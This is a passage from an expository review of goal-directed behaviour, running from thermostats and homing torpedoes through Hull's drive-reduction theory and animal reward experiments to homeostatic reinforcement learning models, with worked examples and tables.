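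The contrast with AI also depends on the system. A language model that produces one reply and stops has no loop in which it compares a result with a target. But a program that has a model write code, run the tests and try again until they pass does have such a loop, and it corrects its own errors much as the Field Guide describes the thermostat doing. Anyone who counts the thermostat as an agent because of its loop would have to count this program too.

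### Four tests

The views in this section and the last agree about how a thermostat works but disagree about whether a stored value that steers correction counts as representing a goal. For Powers, representing means producing a signal that is an analogue of something else, so the reference voltage easily qualifies. McFarland, in a stricter passage, also required that somebody use the information. Four tests help to show how much of this disagreement is about facts.

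The table applies them to the dial thermostat, the heating element and a homing torpedo. The 1943 paper does not describe how the torpedo works, so suppose it has a microphone on each side of its nose and turns toward the louder side until both sides are equally loud.

| Test | Dial thermostat | Heating element | Homing torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone reset the target without touching the sensor? | Yes | No | No, without an added part |
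| Can it get its own goal wrong? | It can misread the room but not its setting | No | Only by its builders' standards |
| Does it choose among different means? | No | No | No, though it can take many paths |
| Does it act for a state it is not now sensing? | Yes, in a weak sense | No | Only if it can predict |

Resetting shows the difference between the thermostat and the heating element most clearly. A candle that makes the thermostat read 2 degrees too high leaves the room at 16.2 degrees, and so does turning the dial down from 20 to 18. The room ends up the same, but the candle changes the reading and the dial changes the setting, which are in different parts of the device. The heating element has only one part, which does the sensing and the heating. A second heater that burns a constant 18 units would warm the room to 19.8 degrees, exactly as if the dial had gone up to 22, but the element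 would still respond to each temperature as it did before.

The torpedo is a harder case for this view. Its target is a difference of zero between its two microphones, and no signal inside it represents that zero. This is Powers's case of a sensor wired straight to a motor. If an engineer added an offset to keep the ship 10 degrees to one side, the torpedo would have a value to reset. Without that offset, the torpedo, which Rosenblueth and colleagues chose as their model of purpose, has less of a stored goal than a household thermostat.

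The test of whether a system can get its own goal wrong is hard to pass. With the candle beside it, the thermostat can read 20 in a room that is at 18, and McCarthy would say it falsely believes that the room is OK, but that is a mistake about the room. If a child knocks the dial to 25, the thermostat isn't wrong about its goal, because on this view its goal is now 25. Only the householder can say that 25 is wrong. A torpedo that follows a noisy decoy is in a similar position, since the difference between its microphones goes to zero just as it would with a ship. The element has no reading separate from its own temperature, so nothing in it could be false.

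On the choice of means, Marken quotes William James's comparison of iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card is put in the way, the filings just press against it, while Romeo climbs the wall between him and Juliet. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a similar standard. It would call an object "wantlike" if it kept changing course on its way down a mountain to avoid getting stuck in ravines, and it counts the thermostat as one of the simplest mechanisms that qualify. The thermostat does badly by James's standard because it can only call for heat. When McCarthy's valve stuck, the family shut the whole system down, let the house cool and then let both floors warm up together. The heating system was physically able to do the same, but it had no mechanism for finding that solution. The torpedo does better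 because it can approach a moving ship from any direction, but it will run into an island that lies in between.

Powers's answer is to stack control systems so that the higher ones act by changing the reference signals of the lower ones. A runner who wants to finish in a certain place adjusts the speed they are trying to hold, so the speed is a goal at one level and a means at the next. A person who wants to get into a house does different things depending on whether the door is locked. Systems of this kind could pass the test, but a single thermostat is only the bottom layer of such a system.

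Acting for a state that the system is not now sensing can mean two things. On the weaker reading, the system needs only a part that represents that state. A thermostat in a cold room qualifies, because its dial represents 20 degrees while its sensor reads 17. The element also warms a cold room, but no part of it represents the warmer state. On the stricter reading, the system must be able to act on something its senses are not supplying at all. Rosenblueth and colleagues contrast an amoeba, which follows the source it reacts to, with a cat, which runs to where the mouse is going to be. The simple torpedo is like the amoeba, and it has nothing to steer by if the ship goes silent. A torpedo that predicted the ship's path would be more like the cat. Rats that stop pressing a lever for a food they have learned to dislike meet a still stricter standard, because they are not tasting the food when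 they stop.

The tests show that the thermostat contains a value that someone can change and that its behaviour then follows. The element doesn't, and none of the three devices picks a different kind of action when its usual one fails. Whether the thermostat has a goal depends on which of these features the word "goal" should require. If error-controlled behaviour is enough, all three devices have goals. If a goal requires a stored value, the thermostat has a goal and the simple torpedo does not, although "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) counts target-seeking torpedoes as purposeful. If a goal requires a choice of means, none of the devices has one, and neither does the Portia spider if its detours come from a fixed rule about horizontal lines.

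The choice of definition does not affect what a person can do with each device. Anyone who can reach a thermostat's dial can give it a new target, whereas changing the element's behaviour means replacing it or adding another heater. In Powers's experiments, the experimenter could not set a volunteer's target directly, so when a volunteer held the bar in the wrong place, the experimenter could only stop and ask them to hold it somewhere else.

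## Drive reduction: need as a motive without a goal in mind

A thermostat has its one response built in, but an animal has to learn what to do about most of its deficits. A hungry rat soon learns to press a lever for food, though nothing in its body connects hunger with levers. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed a mechanism for this learning in which the rat needs no idea of food, unlike the obvious explanation that it wants food and has discovered how to get it.

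### Hull's theory

The mechanism starts with a need, which for Hull is a shortage or excess of something that survival depends on, such as food, water or warmth. A need produces a drive, an uncomfortable state that makes the animal more active. Hunger, thirst and pain all add to a single general drive, which Hull wrote as D. The other ingredient is habit, a learned connection between a stimulus and a response, such as the sight of a lever and the act of pressing it. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, give Hull's formula for combining them:

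tendency to respond = habit strength × drive

Changes in drive also cause learning. A fall in drive soon after a response strengthens the connection between that response and the stimuli present at the time, and a rise weakens it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each successful press closes a tenth of the gap between the strength of the habit and its maximum of 1. Ten presses bring the habit from 0 to about 0.65. With a drive of 60, the tendency to press is 60 × 0.65, or 39. After a large meal the drive might be 10, which makes the tendency 6.5. If a press requires a tendency of at least 10, the rat stops. Its habit is still 0.65, so it will start pressing again when it gets hungry.

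This calculation does not include food. Pellets strengthened the habit in the past because eating them lowered the drive, but a rat that presses the lever today is responding to the lever and its own hunger. It does not need to represent a pellet internally. The rat is goal-seeking in McFarland's sense, and an observer who says that it presses "to get food" is describing the history of the habit.

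Because the drive multiplies every habit equally, it cannot by itself send a hungry rat to food and a thirsty rat to water. Hull's solution was the drive stimulus, the local sensation that accompanies a need, such as hunger pangs. Hunger pangs are stimuli, like the sight of a lever, so the rat can learn one response to them and another to a dry mouth.

If every need adds to one drive, thirst should be able to substitute for hunger. Burton and Balleine cite early experiments in which it did. Rats that had learned responses while hungry kept making them, or made more of them, when deprived of water or even given mild foot shocks. The effect collapsed beyond a certain point.

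Hull was also undecided about what has to fall for a response to get stronger. *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull* (Gondra, 2006), which draws on Hull's notebooks, traces the inconsistency through the 1943 book. In an early statement of the principle, Hull refers to a falling need, with the drive and the drive stimulus in parentheses. His summary of the same chapter favours the drive stimulus, and a note calls this the more probable alternative. The formal postulate, about a hundred pages later, returns to the need. One of Hull's difficulties was that digestion takes time, so a mouthful of food cannot repair an energy shortage when learning is supposed to happen.

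The two main versions of the theory make different predictions. On the need-reduction version, a reward has to repair a physiological deficit. On the drive-reduction version, it only has to lower the animal's drive, which could happen before the deficit changes, or even if it never does.

Hull did try to account for goals. Gondra reports that in the 1920s he thought purpose indispensable to any theory of thinking, and that in 1931 he proposed a mechanical substitute for the idea of a goal. In Hull's account, an animal on its way to food starts to make small parts of the eating response, and the sensations these produce represent the goal. This idea played little part in the 1943 book, and around that time Hull wrote privately that his system dealt poorly with motivation and that a rival, Edward Tolman, dealt better with the pull of expected rewards. *Hull's theory*, a textbook page, sets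 out the factors Hull later added to the formula, including K, the extra motivation that comes from anticipating a reward. Brown's *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), a sympathetic textbook, explains that on this view an expectation of food is just a learned tendency to make the first movements of eating.

### Sweeteners and stomach tubes

Saccharin tastes sweet, provides no energy and passes through the body unchanged. Rats prefer a saccharin solution to water, and animals will run a maze or press a bar for it. In 1950 the psychologists Sheffield and Roby argued from such behaviour that a reward need not correct a deficit.

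Rats that had saccharin available for 165 days in a row showed no decline in their preference for it, though it gave them no nourishment. A defender of need reduction could reply that rats have learned to find sweetness rewarding because sweet foods have usually nourished them, but a reward learned this way should fade when the nourishment never comes. Experimenters also ruled out the water in the solution as the real reward. They had rats run down an alley for dry pellets of saccharin mixed with kaolin, a type of clay, and after 250 trials the rats were still running and eating the pellets.

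These results refute the need-reduction version, unless saccharin has some hidden physiological benefit, as at least one early critic suspected. They don't refute drive reduction, because a sweet taste might briefly lower hunger without supplying energy. Nourishment does matter, though. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that taste alone made animals prefer a food and eat more of it, but was a much weaker reward for work. Animals worked harder over time for sucrose, but not for a sweet taste without calories.

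In the reverse experiment, a rat presses a bar to send liquid food through a tube into its stomach, so it gets the nourishment without the taste. On the need-reduction version, this should work about as well as a meal, since the same calories reach the stomach. In some experiments the rats did not learn to press. They did learn when each infusion came with a taste of saccharin, although saccharin alone was not enough in that experiment either. In studies where rats did work for food by tube, they earned only about 30% of their normal calories. Hungry rats also ran to a place where they could drink milk, but only walked to one where the milk would go straight into their stomachs.

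Food delivered directly into a rat's stomach can act as a reward. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, describes a 1968 experiment by Garvin Holman in which hungry rats drank a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes and then received liquid food by tube. They came to prefer that flavour, although the solution itself contained no calories. The food was more effective at changing the rats' flavour preference than at getting them to press a bar.

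Drive reduction fits the tube experiments better than need reduction does. In the early 1950s Neal Miller, a former student of Hull's, and several colleagues measured hunger by how much milk rats would drink after being fed in different ways. Milk given by tube reduced their later drinking, but the same amount taken by mouth reduced it more. Milk by mouth, the better reward, therefore also lowered hunger more, as drive reduction predicts. Miller's group later found the same pattern with water and thirst.

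An experiment with dogs separates need from drive more clearly. Researchers gave the dogs a full day's calories through a vein and also let them eat freely. The dogs kept eating their usual amount and soon became obese. The experiment did not test learning, but it shows that an animal's motivation to eat can stay nearly as strong when its energy needs are already met. To account for this, a drive-reduction theory has to treat drive as more than a measure of the energy deficit.

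### Animals that seek stimulation

In the 1950s several experimenters showed that animals will work for more stimulation, which contradicts another implication of drive reduction, that they should work for less. Robert Butler put monkeys one at a time into a dimly lit box with solid walls and two small doors, one yellow and one blue. Only the blue door was unlocked, and a monkey that pushed it open could look out at the laboratory for about 30 seconds. The monkeys learned to choose the blue door and went on opening it for hours. In other experiments, rats learned to press a lever that only made the light brighter, and to choose the maze arm that led to a large box full of wooden blocks.

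Harry Harlow, who worked with Butler, thought such results counted heavily against drive reduction, because looking and exploring satisfy no bodily need. Brown replied that the objection applies only to need reduction. A monkey shut in a dim box may be anxious, or may have something like a hunger for seeing, and the view would relieve either. Butler found that monkeys opened the door more often the longer they had gone without anything to look at. They did not learn to open it when the view was of a large dog.

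Brown also found a flaw in Harlow's own explanation that the sights outside arouse a drive to explore. The monkey cannot see those sights until the door is open, so they cannot make it open the door.

Brown's defence is logically sound but hard to test. He admitted that no experiment had completely ruled out a fall in some drive, and it is hard to see how one could if theorists may add drives as needed. He complained that psychologists credited an animal with curiosity if it approached a strange object and with fear if it stayed away, so they inferred the drive from the behaviour it was meant to explain. The claim that looking out of a window relieves a monkey's anxiety is open to the same complaint unless someone measures the anxiety separately.

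Experiments with brain electrodes in the 1960s avoided this problem because the experimenters could turn the motivation on directly. Rats worked eagerly to switch on electrical stimulation at certain sites, mostly in the hypothalamus. When the experimenters gave the same stimulation without requiring work, the rats began to eat, drink or mate. If hunger is a drive, and only a fall in drive is rewarding, stimulation that makes a rat eat should be punishing, yet the rats worked to get it.

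This is evidence against drive reduction itself, not only against the version tied to physiological need. However, an electrode is crude and may activate several circuits at once, one for hunger and a separate one for reward. More precise methods have given mixed results. When some researchers made mice eat by stimulating one group of hunger neurons, the mice later avoided flavours they had tasted during the stimulation, as if the hunger had been unpleasant. Others found that mice would work to turn the same type of neuron on. In a similar experiment on thirst, mice worked to turn the stimulation off. Escaping a drive may therefore sometimes be a reward, but the electrode results make it unlikely that every reward is a fall in drive.

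### Testing for a represented outcome

All these experiments concern what counts as a reward, and they leave open whether Hull was right that the animal needs no idea of what it is working for. In his theory, a rat's habit of pressing a lever changes only through the consequences of pressing it. So if the food goes bad while the rat is away from the lever, the rat should return with its habit as strong as before.

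The reward devaluation test, also known as outcome devaluation, checks this. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) describes a version with rats that had worked for both food pellets and a sugar solution. The researchers put the rats through five two-day cycles. On one day a rat had 15 minutes with one of the foods, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. On the other day it had the other food and a harmless injection of salt water. Half the rats came to dislike the pellets and half the sugar solution. Four of the five cycles took place in the box where the rats had worked, but with the levers withdrawn, so no rat ever pressed a lever and got sick as a result.

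Hull's theory could explain a drop in responding after illness as a general loss of motivation. Using two foods tests that explanation, because in Hull's formula a lower drive weakens every habit by the same proportion. If the rat cuts back only on the response that earned the spoiled food, something in the rat must connect that response with that food.

The test has to take place without food. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* (2013) shows why. After lithium treatment, the rats in this experiment made fewer visits to the tray where the food used to arrive, so they had evidently learned to dislike the food, but they pressed the lever as often as rats that still liked it. When the researchers let presses produce food again, rats that had not been given a dopamine-blocking drug before the test quickly pressed less. By then each press had an unpleasant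 consequence, which would weaken a habit in the way Hull described. A test with food present therefore cannot distinguish a rat that remembers what the lever produces from one that is finding out again.

Both results occur, often in the same kind of animal. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) used a gentler way to lower the value of a drink, letting mice fill up on it for 45 minutes before the test. On another day the same mice filled up on a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed the lever less after filling up on the flavour it had produced. Since they were about equally full on both days, general hunger cannot explain the difference. After long training, however, animals often press just as much for a food they no longer want.

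Hull's theory is therefore a good account of one way animals act, since a well-practised press can be a habit that runs without reference to the food. Early in training, though, the press usually depends on a representation of what it will produce, and Hull's formula has no term for that representation.

### How hunger affects a goal-directed action

A goal-directed rat does not necessarily stop pressing a lever for food when it becomes less hungry. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine and their colleagues, reports experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats less hungry and tested them without food. The rats pressed as much as before, unless they had previously eaten those pellets when they were not hungry.

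According to Burton and Balleine, the same happens in the other direction, and rats that learn to press a lever when well fed do not press more as soon as they become hungry. In another experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, with dry pellets as one food and liquid sugar as the other. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. Although liquid was now more useful to them, the rats favoured the response that produced it only if they had already drunk the sugar solution while thirsty.

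A rat has to eat a food in a given state to learn what it is worth in that state, a process Dickinson and Balleine call incentive learning. Until then, it acts on the old value. A rat that has only eaten the pellets when starving keeps pressing for them as though it were starving, even when it no longer is. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) concludes more generally that learning plays a key role in determining which states make an outcome desirable.

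The rat does no pressing during the meal that changes the pellets' value, so the meal cannot strengthen or weaken a connection between the lever and the press. Yet the rat presses less the next time. The meal must have changed something that stands for the pellets, which the rat uses when it meets the lever again. This is stronger evidence that the rat represents the outcome than if a full rat simply stopped pressing, because Hull's formula also predicts that a full rat will stop.

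Burton and Balleine add that habits respond to changes in drive directly, much as Hull supposed. Goal-directed pressing and habitual pressing therefore respond to the same changes in opposite ways:

| What changes after training | Goal-directed pressing | Habitual pressing |
|---|---|---|
| The rat comes to dislike the food | Falls | Stays the same |
| The rat is less hungry, but has never eaten the food in that state | Stays the same | Falls |
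| The rat is less hungry, and has eaten the food in that state | Falls | Falls |

The middle row is surprising because the animal with a goal in mind is the one that fails to adjust. *An Interface Problem*, a set of philosophy lecture slides, quotes Dickinson and Balleine's view that this indirect link means goal-directed actions are "liberated from the tyranny of primary motivation". It also means that a stored value can be out of date. Even the link between hunger and food seems to be partly learned. Burton and Balleine cite experiments in which rat pups deprived of food did not look for it unless they had already eaten while deprived, and the same was true of water and thirst.

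Some of an animal's responses don't depend on this learning. *Motivational control of goal directed action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) distinguishes incentive learning from the effect of signals that predict food or water, which depends on the animal's current state even if the animal has never experienced the outcome in that state. For example, rats learned that when a metal lever appeared, intensely salty water would be squirted into their mouths. They hated it and shrank from the lever. Experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies lose sodium, a state they had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and licked it, although they had not yet tasted the salt again. A goal-directed response would have changed only after they had tasted the salt in their new state.

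Hull was right that reward depends on need. Need determines how much an outcome is worth, even though a deficit doesn't have to push an animal into action and relief from the deficit doesn't have to be the reward. A sodium-deprived rat finds salt attractive, and a thirsty rat works harder for the sugar solution if it has drunk it while thirsty before. Need affects the sodium-deprived rat immediately, through a signal, but it affects a rat pressing a lever for a represented outcome through what the rat has learned about that outcome.

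These experiments show that value depends on need, but they do not provide a rule for calculating that value. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, complain that research on devaluation has concentrated on how animals learn which actions lead to which results, and has done little to explain how devaluation itself happens. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, provide a rule by reviving Hull's idea in mathematical form, defining reward as a fall in drive.

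## Homeostatic reinforcement learning: reward as movement toward the set point

Keramati and Gutkin's rule combines Hull's drive with reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and it learns by changing the policy to bring in more reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 (γ = 0.9), a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. In the most common methods, the agent estimates the discounted reward each action will lead to and corrects the estimate when the outcome is better or worse than expected. Many neuroscientists think that bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, carry a correction signal of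 this kind.

These methods work with any reward, so they don't explain why anything is rewarding. Programmers choose the reward values. Models of animals often gave each food a fixed value too, although a pellet matters more to a hungry rat than to a full one. Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 paper, *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, proposed that an outcome's reward is the amount by which it reduces drive. Their 2014 paper extended the argument and added simulations of animal experiments.

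### The drive function

Let H stand for the current values of an animal's internal quantities, such as its blood sugar and temperature, and H* for their set points. Each quantity has a gap, its distance from the set point in either direction. The drive, D, turns all the gaps into one number:

D = (gap₁ⁿ + gap₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

That is, raise each gap to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root. The reward for any change is then

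reward = D before − D after

so a change that raises the drive brings a negative reward, or punishment.

The exponents n and m are free parameters. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal with a single unmet need has a drive equal to the square of the gap. If it is 10 units short of food, its drive is 100. A meal of 2 units reduces the gap to 8 and the drive to 64, so the meal is worth 36. The table gives the value of the same meal in other states.

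| Food gap | Water gap | Drive before | Drive after | Value of the meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 10 | 10 | 141.4 | 118.7 | 22.7 |

The meal is three times as rewarding at a gap of 10 as at a gap of 4. At the set point it is a punishment, because it takes the animal 2 units past it. If the animal also badly needs water, the meal's reward falls by over a third. Keramati and Gutkin connect this effect with experiments in which one need suppresses behaviour that serves another, as when hunger reduces sexual behaviour.

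A meal that overshoots the set point is less rewarding than one that reaches it exactly. For an animal 10 units short, a meal of 10 units gives a reward of 100, a meal of 15 gives 75, and a meal of 20 gives none, since it leaves the animal as far above the set point as it was below. Earlier models multiplied the size of the outcome by the level of deprivation, so a bigger meal was always better. Experimenters could in principle distinguish between the two kinds of model by offering very large meals.

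The formula also makes the agent risk-averse. At a gap of 10, a guaranteed meal of 2 units gives a reward of 36, but a coin toss between nothing and 4 units gives 32 on average. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could stay in either of two compartments with the same average supply of food, and it learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

These effects depend on the exponents. With one unmet need, the drive is the gap raised to the power n/m, and a fixed meal is more rewarding to a hungrier animal only if that power is greater than 1, so n must exceed m. For a second unmet need to reduce the meal's reward, m must exceed 1. The condition in the 2014 paper, n > m > 1, is therefore correct. The 2011 paper prints m > n > 2 for the same formula, which puts n and m in the wrong order. For example, with m = 4 and n = 3, the reward of the 2-unit meal would be 0.87 at a gap of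 10 and 1.15 at a gap of 4, so food would become less rewarding as the animal starved.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a later review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), also prints m > n, but correctly, because m is the power in its formula. This is the 2014 condition with the letters exchanged. Combining the inequality from one paper with the formula from the other reverses the condition.

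### Why maximizing reward keeps the agent near its set point

Call the starting drive D₀, the drive after one step D₁, and so on. The discounted total of the agent's rewards is

total = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once at the end of a step and once at the beginning of the next. D₁, for instance, appears as −D₁ and as +γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the other terms in the same way gives

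total = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

D₀ is fixed when the agent starts, so the agent can raise the total only by reducing the sum in the brackets, the discounted sum of its later drives. As long as γ is less than 1, the policy that collects the most reward is therefore the one that keeps the agent closest to its set points over time.

Suppose an agent is 10 units short of food and can change this shortfall by 2 units a step. It could eat at once, taking the shortfall through 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. Or it could get hungrier first, taking the shortfall through 10, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. Both routes end at the set point, and the table gives the total reward for each at three values of γ.

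| Route | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at once | 100 | 98.8 | 88.8 |
| Get hungrier first | 100 | 96.4 | 67.5 |

An agent gains nothing by starving itself a little to enjoy the relief. Getting hungrier gives a reward of −44, and returning to a gap of 10 gives +44 one step later, when the reward is discounted.

With γ = 1, the two routes earn the same total reward. The drives between the first and the last cancel out, so the total is the starting drive minus the final one. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to walking on a hill, where going down is rewarded and going up is punished. If every moment counts equally, the total reward depends only on where the walk starts and ends. If earlier moments count for more, the best plan is to go straight down and stay at the bottom for as long as possible.

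The proof in the 2014 paper covers routes that finish at the set point. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gives the exact version for an episode that stops after T steps in any state:

total = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + … up to step T − 1) − γ^(T−1) × D_T

The last term penalizes the agent for its final drive as if it stayed in that state forever. Since a drive is never negative, the total can't exceed D₀ for any γ up to 1. The agents in Metoyer's experiments begin each episode with a drive of 0.75, so they can receive at most 0.75 in homeostatic reward before it ends. An agent that begins at its set point can't get a total above zero.

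The ceiling holds even if needs grow by themselves between meals, as they do in Metoyer's simulations, but only because that growth reduces the agent's total reward. If a designer rewarded the agent for each meal without penalizing it for getting hungry again, there would be no ceiling, and the agent could collect reward for as long as it kept eating.

Keramati and Gutkin also used the role of γ to explain why animals value a reward less if they have to wait for it. On their theory, animals must discount delayed rewards because otherwise pursuing reward would not protect the body. One referee found this argument "bizarre". It relies on discounting to stop an animal from heating itself to 45 degrees and cooling back down, but an animal that reached 45 degrees would not recover. The referee thought it more plausible that animals discount because the future is uncertain. In their published reply,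 Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation.

A little algebra supports the referee. Any single reward can be split into two parts:

D before − D after = (D before − γ × D after) − (1 − γ) × D after

The first part is a bonus for progress of the kind computer scientists call reward shaping, a link Yoshida and colleagues mention. Over a long life these bonuses add up to D₀ whatever the agent does, so they can't affect which policy is best. The second part is a penalty for whatever drive remains, and it disappears when γ = 1. A designer who dropped the bonus and penalized the agent for its drive at every step would get regulation over any fixed period without discounting. Discounting is necessary because Keramati and Gutkin define reward as a difference, so the need for it is little evidence about what survival requires.

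Another referee pointed out that the result holds only within the theory, since the definition of reward already contains the set point. The objection is fair, and Keramati and Gutkin added "within this framework" to their summary. The result follows almost directly from the definitions. Only experiments can show whether animals' rewards follow the drive function.

### Simulated animals

Hull's theory had trouble with animals that act before they are in need. Keramati and Gutkin worked out a simple case in 2011. A cue warns an animal that it is about to be put somewhere cold, which will lower its temperature by, say, 4 degrees, and it can shiver beforehand. If it does nothing, it will be at its set point and then 4 degrees below. If it warms itself by 2 degrees first, it will be 2 above and then 2 below. With the squared drive, the first course produces drives of 0 and 16 and the second produces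 4 and 4, so the second is better. The best amount of warming is slightly under half the expected drop, because the later deviation counts for less. With γ = 0.9 it is about 1.9 degrees. (This result also requires n to exceed m, which is another sign that the inequality printed in 2011 was a slip.)

The animal in this example anticipates the cold by accepting a small deviation from its set point now to avoid a larger one later. The set point itself stays fixed, whereas theories of allostasis often explain the same behaviour by supposing that the body shifts the value it defends.

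The 2014 paper applies the idea to the rats that warm themselves when a cue predicts alcohol. In the original experiment, the rats received cued injections for eight days, and the resulting fall in their temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose well above normal. In the simulation, each agent saw the cue and chose between warming itself and doing nothing. Alcohol followed an hour later, and the reward for the choice was the discounted change in drive over the next 24 hours. The agents learned to warm themselves and, like the rats, overshot when the alcohol did not come.

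Keramati and Gutkin set the free parameters using the eight training days, then kept the same values for the days without alcohol and the days when it returned. This tests the model better than fitting the whole curve at once. But each simulated agent either warms itself fully or does nothing, and the smooth learning curve in the paper is an average over 500 agents. The model could not reproduce a single rat that warmed itself a little more each day. *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis* similarly criticizes existing models for having no mechanism for anticipation that develops gradually.

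Another simulation reproduces a 1969 experiment with thirsty birds by David McFarland, who later devised the three grades of goal pursuit. The birds had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouths of some birds and through a tube into the stomachs of others. Birds that got the water by mouth switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then slowed down. Birds that got it by tube never switched to the yellow key.

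To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin assume that an animal estimates a drink's effect from taste and other sensations, because it can't wait for digestion to find out. The estimate determines the reward, but the water itself determines how thirsty the animal is afterwards. In the simulation, pecking for water delivered by mouth increases as the agent learns what the yellow key does and falls as the agent approaches its set point. Ordinary reinforcement learning explains only the rise, and a simple feedback model explains only the fall. With parameter values taken from the first experiment, the simulation also matches a second, in which birds stopped after the same total amount of water regardless of how it was delivered.

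The tube result is less impressive than it looks, because the programmers set the agent's estimate for tube-fed water to zero. A mistaken estimate can also explain why animals work for saccharin, if a sweet taste makes them overestimate how much nourishment is coming. But the proof that seeking reward protects the body assumes that the estimates are right on average, so it doesn't cover the saccharin case.

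Keramati and Gutkin handle overeating by adding a bonus, T, to the reward for very tasty food:

reward = D before − D after + T

A simulated agent that started 50 units below its set point returned to it and stayed there when given ordinary food. With tasty food of the same nutritional value, it settled above the set point and ate more in total. With the squared drive, the bonus T has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by T ÷ 2K, where K is the size of a meal. For meals of 2 units and a bonus of 8, the agent behaves as if its set point were 2 units higher, or as if it had no bonus and underestimated its own fullness by 2 units. Someone watching it eat could not tell whether it had a bonus, a higher set point or a wrong estimate of its fullness, the same difficulty an observer has with the heated room. The bonus also removes the ceiling on total reward, since the agent earns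 T again with every meal.

The referee's point about 45 degrees prompted a further simulation to test whether an animal that learns only from experience must visit fatal states to find out that they are bad. The simulated agent starts 30 units from its set point, knowing nothing, and moves one unit up or down at a time. It is unlikely to take many steps away from the set point by chance, and each such step brings a punishment that makes the next one less likely. In a million trials, one agent never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents followed for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units.

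The simulation shows that learners of this kind tend to move back toward the set point. It is weaker evidence that they would survive, since 61 is twice the starting distance and agents in the simulation don't die at that distance. The steps are also small and the punishment is immediate, whereas a real animal can jump off a cliff or eat something poisonous. Oddly, the agents stayed within limits even with γ set to 1, so discounting wasn't needed to keep them there, though it may be necessary for the proof.

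The comparisons with animals are based on the shapes of the curves, and the parameters differ between the rats and the birds. A referee doubted that the theory was falsifiable, because the results seemed to come from "fine tuning of unconstrained parameters". Keramati and Gutkin replied that the main patterns hold for a wide range of parameter values, and added a list of predictions. In one, a lever delivers 1 gram of food per press for an hour and then an eighth of a gram. The agent waits its usual time before pressing, gets far less than it expected, and presses in a burst to make up the shortfall before settling into a faster steady rate. In a standard feedback model, the animal goes straight to the faster rate. They also predicted that an animal offered two outcomes, one that reduces its drive and one that raises it, will first take the one that reduces it.

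### Needs that grow by themselves

In the original theory, the agent's internal state does not change while the agent does nothing, so the agent can reach its set point once and then stay still forever, which no animal can do. The theory also applies the discount factor once per action, however long the action takes. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) try to fix both problems in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*.

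In their version the internal state changes continuously, whether or not the agent acts, and the reward at each moment is the speed at which the drive is falling. The equivalence survives almost unchanged:

total = current drive + ln(γ) × discounted sum of future drive

Here ln(γ), the natural logarithm of γ, replaces −(1 − γ). Since ln(γ) is negative for any γ below 1, a larger total again means a smaller future drive. With γ = 0.9 it is about −0.105, close to the −0.1 of the step-by-step version.

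The agent knows its drive function from the start but has to learn how its body works. One neural network learns to predict how the agent's body and surroundings will change after each action. Another learns to estimate the discounted future drive from any state. The agent usually picks the action that looks best given both networks' predictions, and occasionally acts at random to explore. It senses only how far each bodily quantity is from its set point, not the quantity or the set point. Laurencon and colleagues compare this to hunger, which an animal can feel without knowing how much food its body needs or contains.

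The researchers tested the agent in a simulated two-dimensional world with a different resource at each of several fixed places. It could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep. Muscle fatigue stopped it first from running and then from walking, and beyond a certain level of sleepiness it could only sleep. After training, the researchers mapped the deviation that the agent expected at each place when it lacked a particular resource. The values were lowest near that resource, so the agent had evidently learned where to find what it needed.

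The paper describes this as a proof of concept, and it doesn't test the theory against animals. The resources never ran out or moved, and nothing in the agent's world was random. The drive in this version is also the ordinary straight-line distance (n = m = 2), so hunger alone no longer makes food more valuable, which was part of the purpose of the exponents. A meal of 2 units gives a reward of exactly 2 whether the agent is 10 units short of food or 4, unless some other need is also unmet. If the agent is also 10 units short of water, the reward is 1.34 at a food gap of 10 and 0.57 at a gap of 4. A follow-up, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024), takes the continuous approach further.

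### Evidence and gaps

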